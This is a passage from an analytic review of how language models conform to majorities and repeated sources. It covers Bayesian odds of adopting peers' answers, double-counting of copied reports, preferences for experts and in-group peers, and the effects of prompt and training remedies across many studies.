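Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief, describes the pattern these results share well. The learner starts with prior odds, which express what it believes before hearing from anyone, and multiplies them by a factor that measures the strength of the new evidence. Here the factor is how many times more likely the participants are to choose a word if it is the better one than if it is not.

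When Claude Opus 5.5 answered alone, it chose "apprehension" over "dread" 5 per cent of the time, so its prior odds were 5 to 95, or about 0.053. After one participant had chosen "apprehension", the share rose to 26 per cent, or odds of 0.35, so the first participant multiplied the odds by about 6.7. The second multiplied them by 2.7, raising the share to 49 per cent. The next three together multiplied them by 3.0, raising the share to 74 per cent, and the last five together by only 1.2, raising it to 78 per cent. In total, the ten participants multiplied the odds by about 67.

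If every participant had counted as much as the first, five would have been enough to raise the share to 99.9 per cent. The model's answers changed as if the later participants were mostly repeating the earlier ones. The estimate of the first participant's effect is rough, though, because a word chosen 5 times in 100 could have a true rate anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent.

The same evidence can have very different effects depending on the prior.

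| Chance of choosing the word alone | Chance after multiplying the odds by 67 | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.5% | 49 |
| 11% | 89% | 78 |
| 5% | 78% | 73 |
| 1% | 40% | 39 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 6 |
| 0.0001% | 0.007% | 0 |

This would explain why distant words did not move. A word that never appears in 100 answers might have a true rate of 1 per cent or of one in a million, and 100 answers are too few to distinguish the two. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou compare the adoption of unused words to normative influence, or going along with a group for social reasons, but it can be explained by the arithmetic alone. Words with nearly the right meaning probably start out more likely than distant ones, so the same evidence moves them further.

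But the factor varies between questions. For the same sentence and model, ten participants raised the share of "unease" from 8 to 98 per cent, multiplying its odds by more than 500. In a sentence about the rainforest, they multiplied the odds of "relentless" over "planned" destruction by only 1.7, although the model was already almost evenly divided between the two. A model's prior belief limits a majority's effect, but the weight the majority gets also depends on the question, in ways that nobody has yet explained.

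### Copying when unsure

Theories of social learning predict that learners should copy more when they are unsure. In Henrich and Boyd's simulations, individuals kept the behaviour they had copied whenever their own evidence was unclear. Language models show the same tendency. Zhu and colleagues found that a model had assigned its original answer a higher probability on questions where it never conformed than on those where it conformed at least once. Llama 3 8B conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 subjects of the MMLU test. Zhu and colleagues point out that people also adopt others' solutions more often on harder trials.

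Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found an even stronger correlation across subjects, −0.92, in a much larger test of 23 open models. Four invented peers who agreed on a wrong answer reversed 22.8 per cent of a model's correct answers on MMLU, 54.8 per cent on GPQA (a set of hard science questions), and 71.0 per cent on SimpleQA (which asks for isolated facts, such as names and dates, without offering options). Most of the reversed answers matched the peers' answer.

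Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at correct answers that a model had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer, since these were more likely to reflect knowledge. Four peers still reversed 14.7 per cent of them on MMLU and 34.4 per cent on GPQA. Guessing raises the overall rates but does not explain the whole effect.

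A model's knowledge also seems to matter more than its size. Among the 23 models, those with higher MMLU scores conformed less, but the number of parameters in use (the adjustable numbers inside a model) made no difference. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) found that larger models were more independent. Both findings could hold, because larger models of the same family usually have more knowledge.

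The direction of these results fits the theory, but a learner can copy more when unsure without a special rule for doing so. The table above applies the same factor in every row, yet a word's probability still moves much further from 5 per cent than from 0.1 per cent. To show that a model relies on others more when it is unsure, researchers have to show that the factor itself grows as the model becomes less sure.

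*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) comes closest to such a test. The researchers gave nine models a clue of their own and the choices of one to three advisers, and stated how reliable each was. A medical case, for example, came with a symptom that pointed to the right diagnosis two thirds of the time, and each adviser was right just as often. The researchers then fitted a weight for each source. A weight of 1 means the source had as much influence as its reliability justifies. In a legal task with a reliability of 55 per cent, the advisers' weight was about 1.55 and the clue's was 0.81. In the medical and investment tasks, where reliability was higher, all the weights were below 1.

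The researchers conclude that high uncertainty makes models rely too heavily on the majority, but converting the weights back into factors suggests a less dramatic explanation.

| Task | Reliability of each source | Justified factor | Factor for the model's own clue | Factor for one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.37 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 2.00 | 1.48 | 1.58 |
| Investment | 70% | 2.33 | 2.05 | 1.82 |

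An adviser had less influence in the legal task than in the other two. That influence was still too large, but only because it fell less than it should have when the advisers became less reliable. Models that underweight stated reliability would produce this pattern even without switching to following the crowd.

The balance between the two sources did change. When the clue and the advisers cancelled out exactly, the models followed their own clue 61 per cent of the time in the investment task but only 40 per cent in the legal one. This agrees with the theory. However, the clue and the advisers became unreliable together, and the subject matter also changed. A better test would weaken only the clue and keep the advisers equally reliable. The evidence so far shows that uncertain models are easier to sway, but not that they follow a separate rule of copying when unsure.

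### What the remedies change

Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced conformity in all four families. The effect was large for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and small for the other two, which had conformed little to begin with.

They also proposed two changes to the prompt, both of which reduced conformity in their tests. Devil's Advocate adds a participant who gives a different wrong answer. Question Distillation replaces the list of identical answers with one sentence saying that all the participants chose the same option. Weng and colleagues tried two other changes, telling the model that it is an independent thinker and asking it to double-check its answer. Double-checking helped Llama 3 70B a great deal, but in one test it raised Qwen2 72B's conformity rate from 30.5 to 45.0 per cent.

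All of these tests leave out what happens when the majority is right. Hussain and Nielbo measured both how often a model kept a correct answer against wrong peers and how often it accepted a correction from right ones. On MMLU, their version of double-checking saved an extra 7.9 per cent of correct answers, but the share of corrections that models accepted fell by 15.3 percentage points. Question Distillation gained 5.1 points on the first measure and lost 5.8 on the second. Their own prompt, which favoured neither side, gained 4.9 and lost 10.7. Devil's Advocate had no clear benefit, and on MMLU it made 14 of the 23 models less steadfast.

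In terms of odds, these prompts reduce the factor that the model applies to other people's answers, whether those answers are right or wrong, because the model is given only the answers. To resist wrong answers without also resisting right ones, it needs new evidence. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the models could work out the answer, they kept 7.2 points more of their correct answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections when they reasoned step by step before answering. In subjects that depend on recall, reasoning made no clear difference to either figure.

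### Why a unanimous group hides the adoption curve

The missing-word experiment and most of the other tests here use unanimous groups, so the share of demonstrators who hold the view is always 100 per cent, whether the group has one member or ten. These tests therefore measure only the right-hand end of the adoption curve. They cannot detect conformist transmission there, because even a proportional copier always adopts a unanimous view.

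Testing a model only against a unanimous group doesn't show how it responds to smaller majorities. Suppose two models each adopt a wrong answer 70 per cent of the time when everyone else gives it. The first model's adoption rate is proportional to the share of the group giving the answer, so it adopts the answer of a 60 per cent majority 42 per cent of the time. The second never adopts a minority's answer and adopts any majority's answer 70 per cent of the time. Only the second is conformist when the majority is 60 per cent.

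De Marzo's formula contains only the balance of opinion, so it predicts the same response to one participant as to ten who agree. If the answers that Claude Opus 5.5 gave alone are treated as its response to an even split, the "apprehension" figures give a majority force β of about 0.95 with one participant and 2.1 with ten. Only the second value would pass the strict test for conformity, and it would do so easily, although the share was 100 per cent in both cases.

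Split groups are more informative than unanimous ones. In Asch's experiment, students made only a quarter as many errors when a partner gave the right answer. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* reports that people went along with a majority of over 80 per cent only 5 per cent of the time, far less often than proportional copying would predict. One correct dissenter had a weaker effect on the models that Hussain and Nielbo tested, lowering conformity on MMLU from 22.8 to 15.3 per cent.

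Weng and colleagues kept the number of other agents at six and varied how they split. They report that the conformity rate of Llama 3 70B fell from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent when the majority shrank from six agents to three. In this test, the majority had given wrong answers in earlier rounds and gave the right one in the last. The "conformity rate" is the share of questions that the model originally answered correctly but got wrong in the test, so a high rate here means that the model rejected the majority's final answer, which is better evidence of distrust than of majority-following.

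A second test reversed the order, with right answers first and a wrong one at the end. The models again generally gave fewer correct answers when the majority was larger. However, the dissenters had been wrong in the earlier rounds, and this poor record could have weakened their influence. Qwen2 72B was an exception, since a single dissenter raised its rate from 30.0 to 39.9 per cent.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), small models with seven peers adopted a wrong answer 27.8 per cent of the time when all seven gave it, 25.2 per cent when five did, and 3.5 per cent when three did. The curve rises fastest near an even split, but its slope there is only about 0.8, so it fails the strict test. Averaging across questions may partly explain the low slope. If a model switches abruptly on every question, but needs a small majority on some and a large one on others, the average curve rises gently.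 Rajasekaran and Vasileiou asked the same question hundreds of times. Doing this while varying how the participants split would show the curve for a single belief.

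## Whether models count sources or repetitions

A conformist learner responds to how many demonstrators hold a view, not how many times they state it. Most experiments so far cannot separate these two numbers, because each extra participant also adds another line with the same answer. A model that responded only to repeated text, regardless of who wrote it, could produce much the same results.

### Why a copy is worth less than a second source

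The difference between sources and repetitions matters because agreement is good evidence only when the sources are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by another more likely. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source that is right 60 per cent of the time supports it. The source is 1.5 times as likely to support a true claim as a false one, so the odds rise from 1 to 1.5, a probability of 60 per cent. Three independent sources of this quality raise the odds to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, a probability of 77 per cent. If a single source makes the claim three times, the probability stays at 60 per cent because the repetitions add no evidence.

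The 77 per cent figure is higher than the 64.8 per cent accuracy of a majority vote among three people because it applies only when all three agree. When they split two to one, the majority's claim is only 60 per cent likely to be true.

Many sources are partly independent, like two newspapers whose reporters interviewed the same witness. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide. In their model, a source observes the truth with some error and then issues three reports, each of which may garble the observation. Each report is right 65 per cent of the time. The reports are exact copies if all the errors come from the observation, and independent if all the errors come from the garbling. The table shows the strength of the evidence from three agreeing reports, and the last column converts it into a probability,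 starting from even odds.

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Number of independent reports they are worth | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 68.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

Treating reports that share evidence as independent mainly causes overconfidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) simulated 16 reports that all came from one piece of evidence. A method that treated the reports as independent gave a range that contained the true value 40 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for a method that accounted for their common origin. When each report had its own evidence, the figure was 92.7 per cent for both methods.

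Copies are common in the text that models read. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9 per cent of them, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership and syndication.

### Removing the speaker

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Yibo Hu and Jiaming Qu tested how models respond to an unattributed wrong answer in the context. They used seven sets of multiple-choice questions and six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, then saw its own answer followed by a block of inserted text, and answered again. In the main test, the block contained six lines that all gave the wrong answer the model had found most plausible. The table shows how many correct answers became wrong.

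| Inserted text | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to read the question carefully | 19.7% |
| Six lines giving an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines giving a wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Chattier lines from named people, such as Alice and Bob | 66.8% |
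| The same lines from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The wrong answer therefore had most of its effect without being attributed to anyone, and attributing it to numbered people made it slightly less persuasive. The invalid option shows that the models were not just copying any letter they saw. The rate was still 65.9 per cent when each of the six lines was worded differently, so the effect did not depend on exact repetition. A wrong answer chosen at random was nearly as effective as the most plausible one, with a rate of 60.7 per cent. That small difference is consistent with *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports that models adopt an outside error more often when they already find it plausible.

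However, not every overturned answer shows a model following the text. When all six unattributed lines gave the *right* answer, the models still abandoned 25.7 per cent of their correct answers, far more than after a request to double-check. Inserting the block seems to make models this small change their answers regardless of its content. Hu and Qu also report a rate of 75.4 per cent when they hid the answer options from two of the models, but in that setting a request to double-check alone overturned about 49 per cent.

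A further test on the same two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, varied the number of lines.

| Number of lines giving the wrong answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line repeated, with no speaker | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| A different named speaker for each line | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

Hu and Qu conclude that repeated text can mimic the pressure of a majority, and it can have as large an effect. But each extra copy made the wrong answer less persuasive, so these models were not counting repetitions. They were not simply counting speakers either, since six speakers overturned fewer answers than two. Even without repetition, a single bare statement of the answer was far more persuasive than the same statement from one named person.

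### Whether a bare assertion is evidence

One reply is that a stated answer is still evidence after the speaker is removed. Text that states the answer to a question, as in a textbook or an answer key, is often right, so a model has some reason to take it seriously. On this view, the experiment shows only that models respond to this information even when it isn't attributed to anyone.

Hu and Qu favour a version of this reading, and one of their tests supports it. They kept six identical lines and changed only a short description of where the lines came from. The two models abandoned 98.9 per cent of their correct answers when the description was "a retrieved reference", 97.0 per cent with no description, 91.5 per cent when it was "a person", and 52.0 per cent when it was "an unrelated random string". The lines therefore had less effect when there was less reason to believe them. The fall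 in the rate as copies accumulate also fits this reading, because a copy adds no evidence and six identical lines may look suspicious.

But 52 per cent is still very high for text with no bearing on the question. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) isolates this remaining influence more cleanly. The prompt gave two reasoning models a question with four options and a prediction from a source with a stated accuracy. A source that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than chance, and one that is right 0 per cent of the time rules out the option it names. Both models still moved substantially towards the named option in both cases.

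The size of the effect is also hard to justify. In Hu and Qu's main test, the unattributed lines overturned between 52 and 70 per cent of the correct answers that a model had given a probability above 99 per cent. Lowering a belief from 99 to 50 per cent takes evidence that multiplies the odds against it by 99, but a source that is right 60 per cent of the time multiplies them by only 1.5. The models may have been overconfident at the start, which would make the change more reasonable. Otherwise, they treated an anonymous line as almost infallible. The reply is probably right that models treat a bare assertion as evidence, but they give it too much weight.

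### The same sources with fewer copies

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) varied the number of sources and the number of copies separately. They gave tables of facts about fictional people, places and products to 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Two tables might give different dates of birth for a woman called Sarah Kim, and the model had to choose between them. Because the facts were invented, the models could not answer from what they had learned in training.

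The researchers first established which sources the models preferred. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when a source appeared above each table. They showed the tables in both orders because many models favour a table for its position. Overall, the models ranked government bodies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

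They then set one government table against a social media claim presented in three ways. The last column shows the average percentage-point change in the models' preference from the baseline, in which one user's claim is set against one table.

| Arrangement | Users | Copies of their table | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| The same two users, named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
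| One user, whose table appears twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

The middle arrangement is decisive because it keeps the second source but removes the second copy. A model that counted sources would respond to it as strongly as to the first arrangement, but the average change fell by more than four fifths, and the models went back to preferring the government. When the table appeared twice, attributing the copies to two users instead of one added only about four points.

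One weakness of this comparison is that the middle arrangement mentions the second user only in a few extra words above a table, which a model could give little weight simply because they are easy to miss. A version that stated the second user's agreement in a full sentence, without repeating the facts, would resolve this. Zhu and colleagues' Question Distillation, which replaces the list of identical answers with one sentence, comes close. It reduced conformity, as we would expect if repeated text causes much of the effect.

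Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found a related pattern with real web pages on controversial yes-or-no questions. Four models were each given up to ten documents opposing their initial answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its answer on 75.6 per cent of questions when the documents were paraphrases of one another, and on 63.7 per cent when they were distinct. The other three models showed smaller differences in the same direction. However, when answers did change, it took fewer distinct documents than paraphrases to change them (for Gemini, an average of 1.4 against 2.2).

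### The comparison with people

Schuster and colleagues compare their result to the illusory truth effect, first demonstrated by psychologists in 1977, in which people find a statement more believable if they have seen it before. According to *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), the usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, which psychologists call fluency, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. The effect is stronger after more exposures and weaker after a longer delay. Repetition can outweigh a source's credibility in people, too.

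The resemblance does not hold for every model. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) presented four models with statements in a simulated news feed, then asked them to rate those statements and new ones. Gemma 3 4B rated repeated statements higher specifically on truthfulness. Qwen2.5 7B rated them higher on every quality, which suggests a general preference for familiar text. Llama 3.1 8B rated them slightly higher on truth but lower on other qualities. GPT-5 nano showed no effect on truth and was mildly sceptical of repeated content. Even where a model behaves like a person, the cause may differ, because the model still has both copies in its context when it answers, whereas a person usually has only a feeling of familiarity.

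### Training a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues first told the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice. This weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources.

They then trained Gemma 3 4B to answer as if the copy were not there. They kept one version of the model unchanged, as a teacher, and adjusted a second version, the student. The teacher saw two conflicting tables. The student saw the same two tables, and also a prompt in which one of them appeared twice. Training reduced the quantity

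0.2 × KL(teacher without copy, student without copy) + 0.8 × KL(teacher without copy, student with copy).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The first term preserves the student's ordinary preferences between sources. The second penalises any change the copy causes in the student's answer.

The training used newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government bodies and social media users. When a government table was set against an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 per cent with an added instruction to consider credibility, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government source. Against social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

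This is a good result for a small amount of training, but the training teaches a model to ignore copies rather than count sources. The training examples repeated one source's table and never added a second source. A model trained this way could also ignore the agreement between two witnesses who independently gave identical accounts. The researchers acknowledge that deleting the duplicate table would be easier in such a simple setting, although repeated information in real documents rarely matches so exactly.

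### Newer models and stated origins

The models tested by Hu and Qu and by Schuster and colleagues had to choose between fixed options without reasoning first, and none was a frontier model. In several studies from autumn 2026, researchers included much stronger models and told the models where the reports came from.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which messengers pass on observers' records and the records conflict. In the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, they tested three changes in turn, by repeating the same report, adding a second messenger with the same record, and then using a separate record in place of the shared one. The table shows how much each step changed how often models chose the supported answer, in percentage points.

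| Model | Same report again | Second messenger, same record | Separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |

For all five models, a separate record mattered more than either kind of copy, the opposite of what Schuster and colleagues found. GPT-6 Sol became less likely to favor a claim when its source repeated it. But for Claude Opus 4.7, the two copying steps together moved the choice by 27 points, as much as the separate record did. The results also depend on what else a model knows. In scenarios where observers differed in past accuracy, GPT-6 Sol followed the more accurate observers almost every time, and independence changed its choices by less than one point.

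Shao and colleagues set a harder test that required an exact probability. The prompt described two sources with three reports each and stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect. At a correlation of 0.3, both correctly treated three agreeing reports as worth 1.70 independent ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, overcounted at every level. It treated three exact copies as worth about 2.9 independent reports, which would make an evenly balanced claim 86 per cent likely when the right figure is 65. GPT-6 Luna gave agreeing reports too little weight. Opus and Sol ran with their built-in reasoning on, while Haiku and Luna ran with it off but could still write out some working before the answer. The reasoning setting may account for part of the difference in accuracy. Written working does seem to matter, since Haiku's exact answers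 fell from 375 to 75 out of 998 when a later version of the prompt told it not to show its reasoning.

These results also show why "count each source once" is a poor general rule. The instruction improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies but made them worse when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol had been right without the instruction, and they became less accurate when they followed it on independent reports.

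A model that can do this arithmetic may still fail to apply it when nobody points out the problem. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 evidence from medical trials, which often produce several papers each. On three medical topics, the model picked out the paper from a separate trial in all ten attempts per topic. But when it had to weigh the evidence for a claim, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent support in all five attempts per topic. On two later topics, an instruction to group papers by trial cut this error from four attempts in five to none. Five topics are too few to estimate how common the error is, but they show that a model can recognise a repeated source without discounting it.

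Telling a model that reports share an origin can also make it too sceptical. Metales and colleagues asked models to judge false claims about invented people. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64 per cent of them after one news report and 76 per cent after three identical reports from different outlets. When told in a note that all three came from the same wire story, it accepted none. Three copies of a report should count as one, so the rate should have returned to about 64 per cent. The note did not affect the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, but the number of outlets did. Llama accepted 71 per cent of the claims after three copies from three outlets, and none after three copies from one outlet.

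In the missing-word experiment by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, the prompt did not mention whether the participants were independent, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave later participants much less weight than the first. In the "apprehension" example, ten participants counted as only about 2.2 independent ones. Shao and colleagues cite a standard formula for normally distributed errors, in which *k* sources with correlation ρ are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent sources. With a correlation of about 0.4, the formula gives 2.2 for ten participants, 1.4 for two (1.5 was observed) and 1.9 for five (2.1 was observed). This is one example with a rough starting estimate, but a correlation of that size is a sensible guess for ten people who all choose the same unusual word.

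Repeated text cannot explain all majority-following, since Gemini 1.5 Flash also responded steeply to the size of the majority when Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave it only percentages. But when a prompt lists the answers one by one, an adoption curve does not separate the effect of the number of sources from the effect of the repeated words.

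## Whose agreement carries weight

Independent sources can still differ in how much they know. In the repetition experiments, models favored a government's table over a social media user's, and a panel of professors swayed them more than strangers identified by number did. Such preferences make conformity harder to measure. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* notes that a bias about whom to copy can cause a trait to be adopted at a rate above its frequency, as conformity does with a majority view.

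Suppose 60 of 100 demonstrators hold view A and 40 hold view B. Thirty of A's supporters are experts, and none of B's are. A learner copies one demonstrator and is twice as likely to pick any given expert as any given non-expert. It adopts A with probability 90/130, or 69 per cent, the same as a model with a majority force of 2, although its choice of demonstrator does not depend on which view is more common. If the 30 experts had been among B's 40 supporters instead, it would have adopted A only 46 per cent of the time.

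### Prestige, similarity and success

Prestige bias is a preference for demonstrators whom other people already copy, watch or defer to. Similarity bias is a preference for demonstrators who resemble the learner, for instance in age, accent or group. Success bias is a preference for demonstrators who do well, and the closely related payoff bias is a preference for the behaviour that visibly gets the best results.

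Experimenters can separate prestige from conformity by hiding how many people gave each answer. Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) did this in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, using an online quiz in which 269 people could answer each question themselves or copy a member of their group. They chose whom to copy by ID number, by score or by how often others had copied each member. Participants preferred to use the copying counts when earlier copiers had been able to see scores, but not when earlier copiers had seen only random ID numbers or when participants could see the scores themselves. People therefore treated prestige as a substitute for information about success. Outside the laboratory, prestige is harder to separate from conformity, because when many people copy someone, many people soon agree with that person.

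To test the effect of similarity, the experimenter keeps the numbers fixed and changes only the group label. In *Copy the In-group*, Montrey and Shultz (2021) divided 540 adults into arbitrary groups, so membership carried no information about skill or familiarity. People still preferred to copy their own group, even when they thought its members were less reliable. In *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?*, Bellamy, McKay and colleagues (2022) told participants how a group's choices had split and, separately, whether the group had learned in an environment like the participants' own.

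When researchers can't control what learners see, they fit competing learning rules to the learners' behaviour. *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions* does this for a wild primate, comparing a rule based on how common a feeding technique is with one based on how well it works.

### Experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) put 900 yes-or-no questions to four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1. They included a sentence in the prompt stating that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was wrong about half the time for all three groups. Because the prompt gave the group's size in a single sentence, repeated lines cannot explain its effect.

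The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer after nine sources had given it. Because there were only two options, a model that would have been wrong anyway also matches a wrong group. For comparison, the last column gives the range of the four models' error rates when they answered alone.

| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine other models | No sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
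| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

On reading comprehension, nine other models added about five percentage points to the error rate, while nine experts added about 25. Nine friends had almost the same effect as nine other models.

The researchers also measured the probabilities that Llama 3.3 70B assigned to answers to the reading questions. When the group was wrong, nine experts typically multiplied the odds of the group's answer by about 2,900, compared with 40 for nine other models and 10 for nine friends. If all nine sources were independent and counted equally, these factors would correspond to accuracy rates of 71 per cent for experts, 60 per cent for models and 56 per cent for friends, none of which is absurd. Trusting nine experts who agree is reasonable for a model without information about how the researchers chose the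 answers, although the researchers call adopting a wrong answer harmful conformity.

In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers, so there was no majority to follow. The models being tested rarely changed the answer they had given alone. When they did, they moved towards a human expert 91 per cent of the time on reading comprehension, 95 per cent on reasoning and 81 per cent on moral judgement. They moved towards a friend 40, 38 and 28 per cent of the time on the same three tasks.

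This is clear evidence that models prefer expertise. It is weaker evidence that they prefer people to other models, since the friends were also people and had no more influence than a language model. The experiment did not include a language model with stated expertise, a comparison that would settle the question.

### Scientists, judges, children and chatbots

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, tested 12 open models that can process images. Each model had to pick which of two lines, coloured squares or boxes of dots matched a reference, and the researchers used only images that the model always got right on its own. The prompt then listed up to ten wrong replies from earlier participants. Most models gave the wrong answer more often as the number of replies grew, and some almost always gave it.

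The study follows social impact theory, which the psychologist Bibb Latané proposed in 1981. The theory holds that a group's influence depends on the number of people in it, their strength (such as authority or expertise) and their immediacy, meaning how close they are to the person being influenced, whether socially, in space or in time. It is often written as conformity = f(N, S, I). The experiment tested whether each variable had an effect in the expected direction, not the exact form of the function.

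The researchers varied strength by replacing the word "participants" with a role. Scientists, judges and policemen increased conformity by about 15 per cent on average, while children and chatbots reduced it. Relevant knowledge does not fully explain this, because judges and policemen have no special skill at matching colours. People appear to be more selective. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, they prefer to learn from demonstrators who earned their prestige in the same field.

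In the tests of immediacy, the prompt gave the model a nationality, an ethnicity or membership of a group named by a letter. Models conformed more to replies from their own group than to replies from another group, by as much as 60 per cent in some models. Describing the participants as a few metres away, or their replies as several minutes old, reduced conformity by up to 30 per cent. A participant's distance or a reply's age has no bearing on whether two squares have the same colour, so these effects are hard to justify as a response to evidence.

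### A model's own group

*LLMs Trust Their Own*, a study from September 2026, tested the effect of group membership on 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Its nine tasks ranged from school science to logic puzzles and a version of Asch's line task drawn in text characters. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. The researchers then asked it each of those questions again in a fresh context, with seven peers who had all chosen the same wrong option.

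Without group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time. Llama 3.2 3B did so 40.8 per cent of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent. Excluding Llama 3.2 3B, the average is about 10.8 per cent. The researchers compare the 13.3 per cent with the roughly 32 per cent that Asch found in 1951 (his 1955 article gives 36.8). But the average covers very different tasks. On the text version of Asch's own task, five of the 12 models exceeded 32 per cent, all of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

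The researchers then added one sentence about the model's own group and a label for each peer.

| Groups named in the prompt | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |

The rises above 13.3 per cent are small, and the one for model family could be due to chance. The gap between the two columns is much less likely to be. A 1990 experiment on people, which the study adapts, found the same pattern with a larger difference, with 58 per cent conformity to people's own group and 8 per cent to another group.

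In Pérez Velilla and Smaldino's *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* (2026), a preference for similar demonstrators evolves when their knowledge suits the learner's circumstances. That reasoning doesn't support the models' behaviour here, because a multiple-choice question has the same answer for both colours. Agreement within a model family may even deserve less weight than agreement between families, because models from one family probably share training data and therefore mistakes.

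The AI label seems to have opposite effects in *LLMs Trust Their Own* and in the experiments by Bellina and colleagues, where chatbots had little influence. A likely reason is that the prompt in the first study described the model as an AI assistant and some participants as "AI assistants like you". This wording suggests that those participants belong to the model's own group, whereas "chatbots" alone may suggest an unreliable source. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

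A further experiment separated the effects of similarity and credibility by varying whether the peers had a safety credential, such as having passed an audit, and how the prompt described the model's own status.

| The model's own status | Wrong majority with the credential | Wrong majority without it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Not stated | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| Lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

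On average across the first and last rows, the credential raised conformity by about 14 percentage points, and sharing the majority's status raised it by about seven. A claim of credibility, which the model could not check, therefore had about twice the effect of similarity.

When the models reasoned before answering, conformity to an unlabelled majority fell to 6.7 per cent. They still followed their own group more often than the other group, 8.1 per cent of the time against 5.6 per cent, and the difference is statistically significant in the study's own tests. The researchers therefore go too far in concluding that, once models reason, it no longer matters who holds the wrong view.

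### A dissenting ally

A correct partner greatly reduced conformity among Asch's students, to 5.5 per cent in his 1951 experiment. For the models in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, replacing one of the seven wrong peers with a correct one made no clear difference to average conformity (13.3 per cent before, 14.1 after). But five models conformed more, including Qwen2.5 7B by 9.6 points and Qwen2.5 14B by 4.1, while all four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less.

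| Correct peers out of seven | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models up to 4 billion parameters | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 to 14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 billion or more | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

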